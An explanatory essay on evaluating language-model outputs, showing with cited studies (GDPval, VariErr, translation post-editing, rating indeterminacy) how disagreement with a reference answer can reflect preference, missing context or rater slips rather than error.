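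To check that the frames matter, Underwood and colleagues shuffled them, so that GPT-5.4 received the right question with the wrong setting. Its score fell from 68 to 54 on writing tasks, from 93 to 86 on knowledge and inference, and from 90 to 84 on filling gaps in a text. A model that ignored the frames would have scored the same as before. Many answers still scored well after the shuffle, possibly because the question itself often reveals the setting.

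For 520 simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges whether the candidate is at least as good as the human text. In tests with known answers, it failed to reject wrong answers 2.7% of the time and wrongly rejected right ones about 4.2% of the time. These rates somewhat understate its errors, because Underwood and colleagues had moved questions that it handled badly to a different procedure.

That procedure gives partial credit on the other 346 questions. The judge, here Claude Sonnet 5, first compares the human texts and several faulty answers in pairs, choosing the one that fits the setting better. A statistical model (the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings) then assigns each answer a strength $\theta$, such that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ with probability

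$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Comparisons with all of these answers determine the candidate's strength. Its final score depends on how far it falls below the average human text, which by definition scores 0.90.

In one example, the model has to write as a US Army engineer discussing coastal forts in 1861. The question is whether rifled guns will make the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns obsolete.

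| Answer | Strength θ | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| First human passage | 4.33 | none |
| Second human passage | 1.40 | none |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 5 | 1.34 | suspiciously condensed |
| Imitation by Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 | too sure that rifled guns will win |
| GPT-4o's answer, the candidate | −1.65 | probably the same |
| Passage from 1873 | −2.33 | British terms, later guns |
| Passage from 1864 | −3.12 | about sieges on land, not ships |

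By these estimates, the judge would prefer the first human passage to the second about 95% of the time, but would choose almost at random between the second and Claude's imitation. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that the distances are rough. Still, an evaluator who used the first passage as the only reference and failed anything weaker would probably have failed the second human passage as well.

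Human editors had marked Claude's imitation as partly valid. Across the 346 questions, partly valid answers beat the tested models' answers 69% of the time, while passages from other real sources did so only 20% of the time. The judge's rubric may treat the faults of partly valid answers as less serious, which would help them win. But a separate test that used no rubric also supported the editors' labels.

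GPT-4o scored 0.16 on the question about guns. GPT-5.6 had the best average on writing tasks, 71.7 out of 100, compared with 90 for human text. Part of that gap depends on fine judgments. When six people compared 90 pairs of answers, many chosen to be difficult, they agreed with each other 67% of the time and with the automatic scores 69%.

### When the reference writer knew more

Sometimes a model appears to ignore context it never received. In a *Chronologic* question based on a novel from 1892, the model has to write what a character called Yealh-neddy says as his boat leaves. He announces that he has cut a captive's bonds and asks for her to be healed. In the novel, he addresses an "old woman" and says he will want the captive when he returns. Neither the old woman nor his plan is in the prompt, so a model can include them only by luck.

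The restaurant reference has the same problem. It recommends a place "near the station", but the prompt doesn't mention a station. Whoever wrote the reference knew the town and perhaps where the user lives. A candidate answer that recommends a restaurant elsewhere therefore doesn't ignore anything in the prompt.

Prompts that lack necessary context are common. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 prompts from five sets used to test language models. GPT-4o classified 18% of them as missing essential information (for example, "What is the best team in the league?") and 19% as subjective. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the prompts, just over half, needed more context.

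Malaviya and colleagues supplied this context as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might establish that the user has high blood pressure. They asked human and model judges to choose between two models' answers, varying who saw the context. The table shows how often the judges preferred GPT-4o and how often they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash; the rest were ties.

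| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o / Gemini | Judges: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Only the graders | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Graders and models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

When only the graders saw the context, they judged the answers by conditions the models had not been given. This setting can show which users a model's default answers suit, but counting the failures as errors would be unfair. People's preferences hardly changed until the models were given the context too, whereas the judges switched to preferring GPT-4o as soon as they saw the context themselves.

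Agreement between judges doesn't reveal the problem. For this pair of models, the judges agreed with each other 68% of the time without context, 75% when both they and the models had it, and 78% when only the judges had it, which was the setting least fair to the models.

Before calling an answer context-blind, an evaluator can take four steps:

1. **Find the condition in the prompt.** The evaluator should be able to point to the words that the answer ignores, or explain what they imply. "Vegetarian" rules out the steak place, but nothing rules out a restaurant far from the station.
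2. **Compare what the writer and the model received.** The writer may have seen earlier messages, an attached file or the source text.
3. **Ask other people to answer from the prompt alone.** If several competent people miss the same condition, the prompt probably doesn't convey it.
4. **Add the missing fact and run the model again.** If the new answer still ignores the fact, the model has a problem with context. If the new answer is fine, the old prompt was probably at fault, unless it already implied the fact and the model should have worked it out.

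Some prompts leave out information that a competent person would notice was missing. One of Malaviya and colleagues' prompts asks how long a child will need therapy before learning to speak, which depends on the child's age and diagnosis. A model can't be expected to guess either, but it should ask about them or explain how they affect the answer. Replying only "six months" is an error, even if the reference gives the same figure.

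## Acceptable answers that the human writer would not have chosen

"Try Luigi's on Mill Street, which has good vegetable lasagne" makes sense, is grammatical, and takes account of the vegetarian sister. It has none of the faults described so far. The reference writer just had another restaurant in mind. Both answers are in the acceptable set, so the choice between them is a *preference*.

### Whose preference it is

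A preference may belong to the reference writer, a client or a whole population. Each kind can become a requirement, but under different conditions.

| Whose preference | Example | When going against it is an error |
|---|---|---|
| The reference writer's taste | Likes the Indian place | If the user asked for Indian food |
| A client's house style | Wants "sign in", never "log in" | If the brief includes the style rule |
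| A population's leaning | Seven in ten readers like the shorter answer | If the prompt asks for a short answer |

In every row, the preference becomes a requirement when the prompt or the brief states it. Luigi's is an acceptable answer to "Where should I take her to eat?" but not to "Which Indian restaurant should I take her to?" A rule in an attached style guide also counts, as long as the model received the guide. Some requirements are too obvious to write down, such as not opening a letter of condolence with a joke. For these, the evaluator can check whether other competent people, given the same brief, would take them for granted.

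An answer isn't faulty just because fewer people prefer it, but popularity is easy to mistake for a standard of correctness because it comes as a percentage. In the earlier example with four answers, D was as acceptable as A, though only a quarter as many people gave it. A company choosing a default style still has good reason to care what most people prefer.

### House style in translation

Translation agencies record what reviewers change in professionals' work, and these records are good evidence of how many changes correct errors. In *Automatic Correction of Human Translations*, Lin, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) collected 35,261 sentences that professionals had translated from English into German for three companies, along with the changes more senior translators made. The reviewers changed 29% of the sentences for ASICS (sportswear marketing), 20% for Emerson (names of industrial products)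 and 8% for DigitalOcean (software tutorials).

Lin and colleagues sorted the corrections into three groups:

- *Monolingual errors* are visible in the German alone. They include typos, bad grammar and awkward wording.
- *Bilingual errors* are visible only when one compares the German with the English. In one example, the translator left out a processor's model number.
- *Preferential edits* bring the text into line with the customer's stated terminology or style. For a "spring clamp style", one translator wrote *Federklemmenart* and the reviewer changed it to *Federklemmenbauform*, though both are reasonable German.

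For each type of correction, the table gives the share of corrected sentences that had at least one, so a sentence can count in several rows. For comparison, the last column covers 100 corrections of machine translations from a 2021 competition.

| Type of correction | ASICS | Emerson | DigitalOcean | Machine translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 13% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Grammar | 41% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
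| Awkward wording | 22% | 0% | 20% | 74% |
| Bilingual | 22% | 70% | 32% | 5% |
| Preferential | 7% | 24% | 40% | 6% |

A single translator labelled only 50 corrections each for Emerson and DigitalOcean, so a figure of 40% could easily be ten points off. Of all sentences, corrected or not, about 2% had preferential edits for ASICS, 5% for Emerson and 3% for DigitalOcean.

"Preferential" is a little misleading here. The translators were experienced with the customer's work, and the customer's requirements ruled out *Federklemmenart*, so for them it was an error. For a model that received only the English sentence, the same word would be a good answer. An evaluator who uses the reviewed translation as the reference would mark the model down for breaking a rule that was not in its input.

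Lin and colleagues have no category for edits made to suit the reviewer's own taste, so these probably ended up under "awkward wording", together with real faults. In one example there, the reviewer changed *Verkehr* (traffic) to *Datenverkehr* (data traffic) in a sentence about a server, which is arguably clearer but hardly corrects a mistake. Lin and colleagues also left out the heaviest revisions, in which personal taste may well play a larger part, because they wanted to study small corrections.

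### Marking errors and rewriting sentences

People change much more of a text when they rewrite it than when they only mark what is wrong. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, recruited ten native German speakers, mostly translation students, to work on machine translations of TED talks. Each person marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100 by rewriting them, and could choose either method for a further 100.

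| | Marking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences left untouched | 26.20% | 0.29% |
| Agreement between people (α) | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Agreement of one person with their own earlier work (α) | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The translations in the two conditions scored similarly on automatic measures of quality, so the instructions probably explain most of the difference in the first row. People who were rewriting changed more than twice as many words, including in sentences that were already accurate and fluent.

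One machine translation of "It was a thick forest" was *Es war ein dicker Wald*. The adjective is wrong, because *dick* means thick as in fat, and a dense forest is *dicht*. Correcting that one word would give *Es war ein dichter Wald*, but the editor wrote *Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald*, which also replaces the plain "it was" with a wordier phrase. The machine translation has an F1 of 0.80 against the one-word correction and 0.33 against the rewrite. The mistake is the same in both cases, so distance from a rewrite overstates how much was wrong.

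Marking has the opposite weakness, because it misses some errors. A person can't mark a missing word, so the annotator left no mark where one translation omitted "ordinarily". Marks also can't show that words are in the wrong order. People agreed less about markings too, both with each other and with themselves. The 26.20% is therefore an unreliable estimate of the share of faultless sentences, and the true share is probably lower.

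Rewriters also missed errors while making unnecessary changes. The software name "cadnano" became "Caboano" in one translation, and the editor did not correct it. Kreutzer and colleagues found that mistakes of meaning tend to go uncorrected when the sentence reads well and has more obvious problems elsewhere.

The share of edits that are stylistic also depends on the type of text. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, studied professional corrections of machine translations from English into Sinhala. The editors could improve the style but didn't have to. In news, they mostly fixed punctuation and spelling. In literature, GPT-5.2 classified 49.5% of the edits in 200 corrected sentences as purely stylistic. Three native speakers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with one another fairly well (Fleiss' κ = 0.70, where 1 is perfect).

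Translation edit rate, a common measure of translation quality, is roughly the number of word changes per 100 words needed to reach the corrected version. It was 25.0 for literature and 7.9 for news. But about half of the corrected literary sentences may have had no error, so an edit rate three times as high may not mean three times as many errors.

Wijesiri and colleagues also trained models to reproduce the corrections. The models' edits brought news text closer to the editors' versions but took literary text further from them. On literature, a small Gemma model scored 25.9, worse than the 25.0 for the unedited machine translation. Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the literary edits were too inconsistent to learn from. This seems plausible, since a model can learn a house rule from repeated examples but can't easily predict when an editor will choose to rephrase something.

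### Comparing a model's work with an expert's

Counting changed words would be useless for long professional work, so *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts choose the better of two pieces of work. OpenAI's GDPval dataset has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are openly available. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The open tasks took an expert nearly seven hours on average.

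For the 220 open tasks, the comparison worked as follows:

1. A model received the request and the files and produced its own deliverable.
2. Another expert in the same occupation saw the two deliverables without labels and ranked them, with ties allowed.
3. That expert explained the choice in writing.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The labels were hidden, but the style sometimes revealed which model had written an answer. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

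The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The experts preferred the human work in the other 52.4%, but this doesn't mean that the model's work was wrong in all of those cases.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model, 0 if the grader preferred the human and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores $H_1$ and $H_2$, agreement is

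$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

If one grader records a win and another a tie, that counts as half agreement. Agreement averaged 71%, while two people tossing coins would reach 50%. The 71% is close to the 67% that Underwood and colleagues found for their difficult pairs of historical imitations. Agreement was higher on weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from an expert's. As models improve, the result of a comparison therefore depends more on who does the grading.

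### How bad the losses were

Patwardhan and colleagues then took tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was.

| Verdict on GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 3% | harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis |
| Bad | about 26% | unfit for use |
| Acceptable but weaker | about 48% | usable, but the human's was stronger |
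| Better than the human's | about 23% | the new grader disagreed with the first one |

So in about seven in ten of these ratings, the losing work was usable or even better than the expert's. GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If the re-rated cases are typical, at most 18% of its deliverables both lost and were unfit for use. Counting every loss as an error would give an error rate more than three times as high.

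The 18% excludes deliverables that won or tied despite being unfit for use, which could happen if the expert's work was no better. The four options also refer to "the model" and "the human", so the new graders presumably knew who had produced each deliverable, which may have influenced them.

### The reasons graders gave

In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' written explanations by the fault they mentioned. The table gives each fault as a percentage of all the graded model's deliverables, including those that won.

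| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Requested deliverable missing | 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Required content missing | 3.8 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Required visuals missing | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Wrong format | 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Unusable file | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Broken formatting | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 8.2 |

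Nearly all of these are errors rather than preferences. An answer that omits a requested chart is unacceptable. Broken formatting is less clear-cut, since it could mean anything from unreadable text to a layout the grader disliked.

The faults listed for GPT-5 add up to about 18% of its deliverables, but it lost on up to 61%, so most of its losses have no listed fault. In some cases the grader's explanation was probably too vague to classify, and in others the grader may have just preferred the expert's version. The 18% total matches the estimate from the re-rating, but the two measure different things, so the match could be a coincidence.

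These categories are rough. The October 2025 version of the paper reported that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, but in the later table its failures to follow instructions are more common than its formatting faults (10.0% versus 5.9%). The table also covers only the reasons graders gave, so it can miss faults that didn't decide the comparison. For example, more than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. A longer prompt telling it to check its files eliminated the squares and, together with other advice about checking its work, raised its win rate by five points.

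### What happened with shorter prompts

Experts rated 89% of the open tasks as well specified, so the prompts usually stated what the client wanted. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on shortened prompts, which averaged 42% of their original length and left out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, which they attribute to difficulty working out the missing context.

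Part of the drop may reflect preference. A model that picks the wrong figures from a spreadsheet has made an error, even if nobody told it where to look. But a model that chooses a different sensible layout once the formatting instructions are removed has broken no requirement, though it may still lose to an expert whose work follows the original instructions. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

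### Current results

Models have improved a great deal on GDPval since then. The table shows the share of comparisons that each model won or tied, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026).

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 therefore lost 15% of its comparisons. If 29% of the losing answers were unfit for use, as with GPT-5, about 4% of all its answers would be unfit. This is only a guess, because a stronger model may lose for a different mix of reasons.

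Newer scores are harder to find. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval result when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

Published figures also don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties. A tie means the grader judged two pieces of work equally good, so only the second figure counts an equally good alternative as a success. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* instead uses Elo ratings, like those in chess, and fixes the scale by giving the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. These ratings compare models with one another, but don't measure how many of a model's answers are acceptable or how often an expert would prefer them to a person's.

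### Whether "acceptable but weaker" is only taste

Calling the 48% a matter of preference is arguably too generous. Patwardhan and colleagues' example of an acceptable but weaker answer is one that lacks helpful detail. Nearly everyone would rather have the detail, so the human's work is better in a way that doesn't depend on taste.

The re-rating is a partial test of whether the choice between two usable deliverables is pure taste. If it were, with experts evenly divided, a new grader would reverse the first verdict about half the time. Of the re-rated deliverables, 29% were unfit for use, and the new grader again preferred the human's work in 48% of cases and preferred the model's in 23%. Among the usable 71%, the new graders therefore upheld the first verdict 68% of the time and reversed it 32%.

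The new graders upheld 68% of the verdicts, which is more than pure taste would produce but much less than one would expect if the human's work were clearly better every time. Suppose each pair is either a clear human win, which every expert would recognize, or a toss-up. Then about 35% of the pairs would have to be clear wins and 65% toss-ups. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because real pairs surely lie on a continuum and the new graders couldn't choose a tie. But the objection seems right for a substantial minority of the "acceptable but weaker" cases and wrong for many others.

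Some acceptable answers are better than others, and people sometimes agree almost unanimously on which they prefer. A weaker answer can deserve a lower score in a ranking without being an error.

However, agreement between graders doesn't prove quality, because they can share a bias. The experts may have agreed that one report was better because it sounded more confident.

### What a single preference score hides

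*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what people reward when they give one overall score. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group recorded which of ten faults each text contained. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four models and by people.

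A regression then estimated how much each fault lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt lowered it much less, so a text could get a good score despite being wrong. Four of the faults had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so this doesn't show that people don't care about them.

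Hosking and colleagues also had models write in an assertive or a cautious tone, and checked some of the texts for errors themselves. Crowd workers missed some of the factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68). That alone would be weak evidence of bias, since good answers may sound more confident. The finding about missed errors is stronger evidence because Hosking and colleagues varied the tone deliberately and compared the workers' marks with their own.

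Asking about each fault separately helps but doesn't completely solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that answered a different prompt. The workers rightly called it irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors in it, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their poor overall impression seems to have affected their answers to the specific questions.

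These were crowd workers judging models from 2023. GDPval's graders were experts who spent more than an hour on each comparison, so they were probably less swayed by a confident tone. Still, they cited factual errors in only 2% to 3% of deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that such errors are relatively rare. They may be right, but the graders may also have missed some, since a wrong figure is harder to notice than a missing chart.

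GDPval offers newer evidence that one overall verdict can combine very different qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially good at layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did better on tasks that required only text. A reader who needs accurate text and doesn't mind plain slides could reasonably choose GPT-5 despite its lower overall score. Automated graders may also be biased. OpenAI's grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time on average, but less often when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers.

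A grader's reason for preferring one answer is more informative than the preference itself. Suppose an expert prefers the human's report because the model's report omits the delivery dates. If the request asked for the dates, the omission is an error. If it didn't, but most clients would find them useful, the human's report is better and the model's is still acceptable. If instead the expert preferred the human's report only for its tone, someone else might reasonably choose the model's.

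## Procedures that separate error from preference

Two people who disagree about an answer may both have good reasons, or one of them may have misread it. Suppose three out of four people accept the Luigi's answer and the fourth rejects it. The fourth may have overlooked the words "vegetable lasagne", or may reasonably think that someone who lands at six will want to eat near the airport. The vote is three to one either way, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

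Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of the split but doesn't explain it. If 25 out of 100 people reject the answer, they may have read it less carefully than the others, or more carefully. Even a unanimous vote can be wrong, since everyone may have missed the same word. To find out, an evaluator needs people's reasons and has to check whether they still stand by them later.

### VariErr, step by step

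Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a procedure on this idea in *VARIERR NLI*. They had people do natural language inference, labelling a statement's relation to a text as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Often more than one label is defensible. The choice between them is a matter of interpretation more than taste, but as with the restaurants, several answers can be acceptable while others are mistakes.

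1. Four annotators labelled the same 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a sentence explaining each label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month passed.
3. The same four people judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. For each one they said whether it made sense for its label, with "I don't know" as a third option.
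4. An explanation counts as *self-validated* if its author says yes, and as *peer-validated* if at least two of the other three annotators say yes.
5. A label counts as an error if none of its explanations is self-validated.

In ordinary adjudication, annotators discuss an item until they settle on one label, and anyone who changes their label is counted as having made an error. Every valid minority label is therefore treated as a mistake. The procedure here did not require annotators to agree, so an item could keep two different labels.

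In one item, annotators read that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and they had to judge the statement "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

| Label | Annotator | Explanation | Author's later verdict | Others who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4 | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | rejected | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | 1 | the text says how low the price may be, not how high | accepted | 3 of 3 |
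| Neutral | 3 | the text doesn't give the maximum cost | accepted | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | 2 | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | rejected | 2 of 3 |

In the first round, the four annotators used all three labels on this item, so it looked hard. After the second round, only "neutral" was left. Annotator 4's explanation repeats part of the statement, and nobody accepted it. Annotator 2 also withdrew "contradiction", which seems right, since a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. But two of the others accepted Annotator 2's explanation, so peer-validation would have kept a label that self-validation removes.

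Some withdrawn labels are simple mistakes. For a text about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator chose "contradiction" and explained it well, but also chose "entailment" because "the speaker does not understand". The text has no speaker, so the annotator probably meant that explanation for a different item. All four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it.

### What the second round changed

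| | Explanations left | Agreement (α) | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before validation | 1,933 | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Self-validated only | 1,712 (88.6%) | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Peer-validated only | 1,601 (82.8%) | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The α here gives partial credit when two people's sets of labels overlap. Part of the rise to 0.69 is automatic, because peer-validation removes labels that other annotators reject. The rise to 0.50 is more informative, since it depends only on annotators' verdicts on their own explanations. Slips evidently caused some of the original disagreement, but much of it remained. Items still had an average of 1.5 labels that at least one of the annotators who chose them stood by.

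Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained an error that its own author identified. That figure seems to count every item in which an author rejected at least one explanation. Under the stricter rule in step 5, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, so at most 26% of items contained one. Both shares are probably higher than in an ordinary dataset, because all 500 items came from a collection limited to items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

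The procedure is slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item.

### How well vote counts find errors

The dataset can be used to check whether a simple vote would have found the same errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious in several ways, and counted how many of the top 100 were errors by their own later judgment. One ranking used existing labels from 100 crowd workers per item.

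| Basis of the ranking | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| How improbable a small model found the label during training | 24 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4's rating of the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest endorsements from the other annotators | 47 |

An unpopular label is more than twice as likely to be an error as a randomly chosen one. Even so, about two thirds of the labels the crowd's votes singled out were not errors, so discarding them all would have removed more good labels than bad ones.

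For GPT-4 and the rankings based on human judgments, at most 11 of the top 100 labels were valid labels on items with a single right answer. Nearly all the other false alarms were valid labels on items with several right answers. So these methods detected disagreement about an item, but often couldn't identify whether it came from a mistake.

Four trained annotators did better than 100 crowd workers, though the comparison slightly favours the annotators because they also decided what counted as an error. GPT-4 did nearly as well as the annotators' peers, but unlike the small model, it was given the explanations.

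### When people may give only one answer

Raters can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake and everyone understands the question in the same way. If a rater thinks "yes" and "no" are both reasonable but the form allows only one answer, they have to pick, and other raters may pick differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how this affects tests of language-model judges, which evaluators usually check against human ratings. They compare *forced choice* ratings, in which the rater selects one option, with *response set* ratings, in which the rater selects every option they consider reasonable.

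An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives the full model. For a single item,

$$O = F\,E\,\theta^*$$

Reading from right to left:

- $\theta^*$ lists the share of people who would endorse each response set if they were careful. It represents real differences in interpretation.
- $E$ is a table of slips. It gives the probability that someone with one response set in mind records another.
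- $F$ gives the probability that someone with a particular response set picks each option when only one is allowed.
- $O$ is the result, the share of people who choose each option.

Suppose the question is "Is the Luigi's answer helpful?" Yes, because it names a vegetarian dish; no, because it doesn't explain how to get there. Let 30% of people find only "yes" reasonable, 20% only "no", and 50% either. Now let 10% of each group slip, half of them into each of the other two groups. The shares become 30.5%, 22% and 47.5%. Finally, suppose that people who find both options reasonable are rather strict and say "yes" only 20% of the time. Then

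$$O_{\text{yes}} = 0.305 + 0.2 \times 0.475 = 0.40, \qquad O_{\text{no}} = 0.22 + 0.8 \times 0.475 = 0.60$$

The majority verdict is that the answer is unhelpful, even though 80% of people, when they judge carefully, think "yes" is a reasonable rating. The forced choice caused all of the distortion in this example, since the slips did not change the final split.

An evaluator cannot tell from the votes how many people find both options reasonable. A second population would also vote 40 to 60 if nobody in it found both reasonable, 40% thought only "yes" was right, and 60% thought only "no" was. The vote gives the evaluator two numbers, but there are three unknown shares, so the same vote fits both populations. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, an evaluator can recover the response sets from forced choices only if every response set has its own option. Here, adding "either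 is reasonable" and telling people to use it whenever it applies would be enough.

### How forced choices favour the wrong judge

Now suppose an evaluator has to choose between two judges, and ignore slips to keep the numbers simple.

| | Finds "yes" reasonable | Finds "no" reasonable | Says "yes" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Judge A | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 40% |

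Judge A has the same views as the human raters but says "yes" 80% of the time when both options seem reasonable. Judge B has different views that happen to produce the same votes as the raters. Only B matches their majority verdict, and comparing the full distribution of votes also favours B. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing response sets, meaning the options each rater considers reasonable, because only that comparison identifies A as the better match.

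In the final version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges chosen with the usual validation methods performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The figure was 34% in the earlier version, which used five models and one collection of online comments rated for toxicity.

The earlier experiment's results also depend heavily on what people would have put in their response sets, which the researchers had to assume because the existing ratings were forced choices. They varied the rate at which people would have endorsed an option they had not chosen. At a rate of zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decisions as people about which comments to filter 61% of the time, and Mistral Small only 6%. At 0.3, Mistral Small matched people 84% of the time and Sonnet 55%. The usual methods selected Sonnet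 in both cases. An evaluator with only forced choices therefore can't tell which of the two judges is better, and "as much as 31% worse" describes a possible loss under some assumptions, not a measured one.

In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, a 30% slip rate in the human ratings usually affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did. Slips affect every judge's score, so they tend to leave the ranking of judges unchanged, whereas forced choice can shift human and judge ratings in opposite directions. Slips do more damage when the evaluator wants to estimate how common something is, such as the share of toxic answers.

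The simulations also suggest that giving raters a form with an option for every response set could save money. One rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form that lacked some of those options.

Researchers use "error" in different ways. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) also separates task ambiguity from random slips, but counts both as error and calls the first "systematic". It treats ambiguity as largely unavoidable, and slips as reducible because they come from things like tiredness or missing expertise. An error rate that includes ambiguity can't fall to zero, however good the annotator is.

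### Applying this to free text

These studies deal with a few fixed labels or ratings, whereas someone who writes a reference chooses from an unlimited number of answers, most of which never come to mind. Writing "the Indian place" is therefore an extreme kind of forced choice, and it doesn't show that the writer would have rejected Luigi's. The simplest way to find out is to ask the writer whether Luigi's would also have been acceptable.

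A version of the procedure for free text could work like this:

1. The writer gives a reason along with the reference, such as "It's close, and half the menu is vegetarian."
2. Some weeks later, the writer gets the prompt again with several unlabelled answers in random order. They include the reference, the candidate, and at least one answer that is known to be bad, such as the steak place.
3. For each answer, the writer says whether a competent person could have given it. To reject one, the writer has to point to whatever in the prompt rules it out.
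4. Other people who know the subject do the same.

In step 3, the evaluator has to ask whether an answer is acceptable. If the evaluator asks which answer is best, the writer will probably choose the reference again, which doesn't show whether Luigi's is acceptable. In GDPval's re-rating, new experts answered a similar question and judged most of the losing work usable.

| Writer's later verdict on the reference | Verdict on the candidate | Likely explanation |
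|---|---|---|
| acceptable | acceptable | The difference is a preference. |
| acceptable | unacceptable | The candidate has an error, if the writer's reason holds up and others agree. |
| unacceptable | acceptable | The reference was a slip. |
| unacceptable | unacceptable | Both are faulty, or the prompt is unclear. |

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested a second review on free text, although their raters checked error marks rather than whole answers. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of news from Chinese into English and English into German. Later they reviewed existing marks, either their own or another translator's, without knowing whose they were.

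| | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks, compared with the old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own marks | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator's marks | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |

The translators deleted about one in ten of their own marks. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators failed to endorse a similar share of explanations, 11%, on a second look, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence. A mark was probably a slip if the translator who made it later deletes it. If only a second translator deletes it, the two may have different standards, or the first translator may have made a mistake they can't see.

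The translators also added many marks on the second reading, even when reviewing their own work, so a translation with no marks after one reading may still contain errors. The second reading made the marks more reliable. After separate groups of translators had each reviewed their marks, agreement between the groups about which of two translations was better rose from 57% to 66% for English–German and from 53% to 57% for Chinese–English. The groups had not seen each other's marks, so they can't have agreed by copying.

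Some benchmarks check disputed answers without going back to the writer. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of problems from theoretical physics research, has a rule for model answers that disagree with the reference solution. The graders check both the answer and the reference against the conditions in the question, and look for mistakes in the question and the reference before marking the model wrong. They then apply the same decision to every model. One question asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to $N$ or to $\log N$. The graders accepted either reading, as long as the answer stated which one it used and used it consistently.

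Checking an answer against the question works well for physics derivations. It works less well for restaurant recommendations, because the prompt doesn't settle which place to choose, so the evaluator has to rely more on people's judgment.

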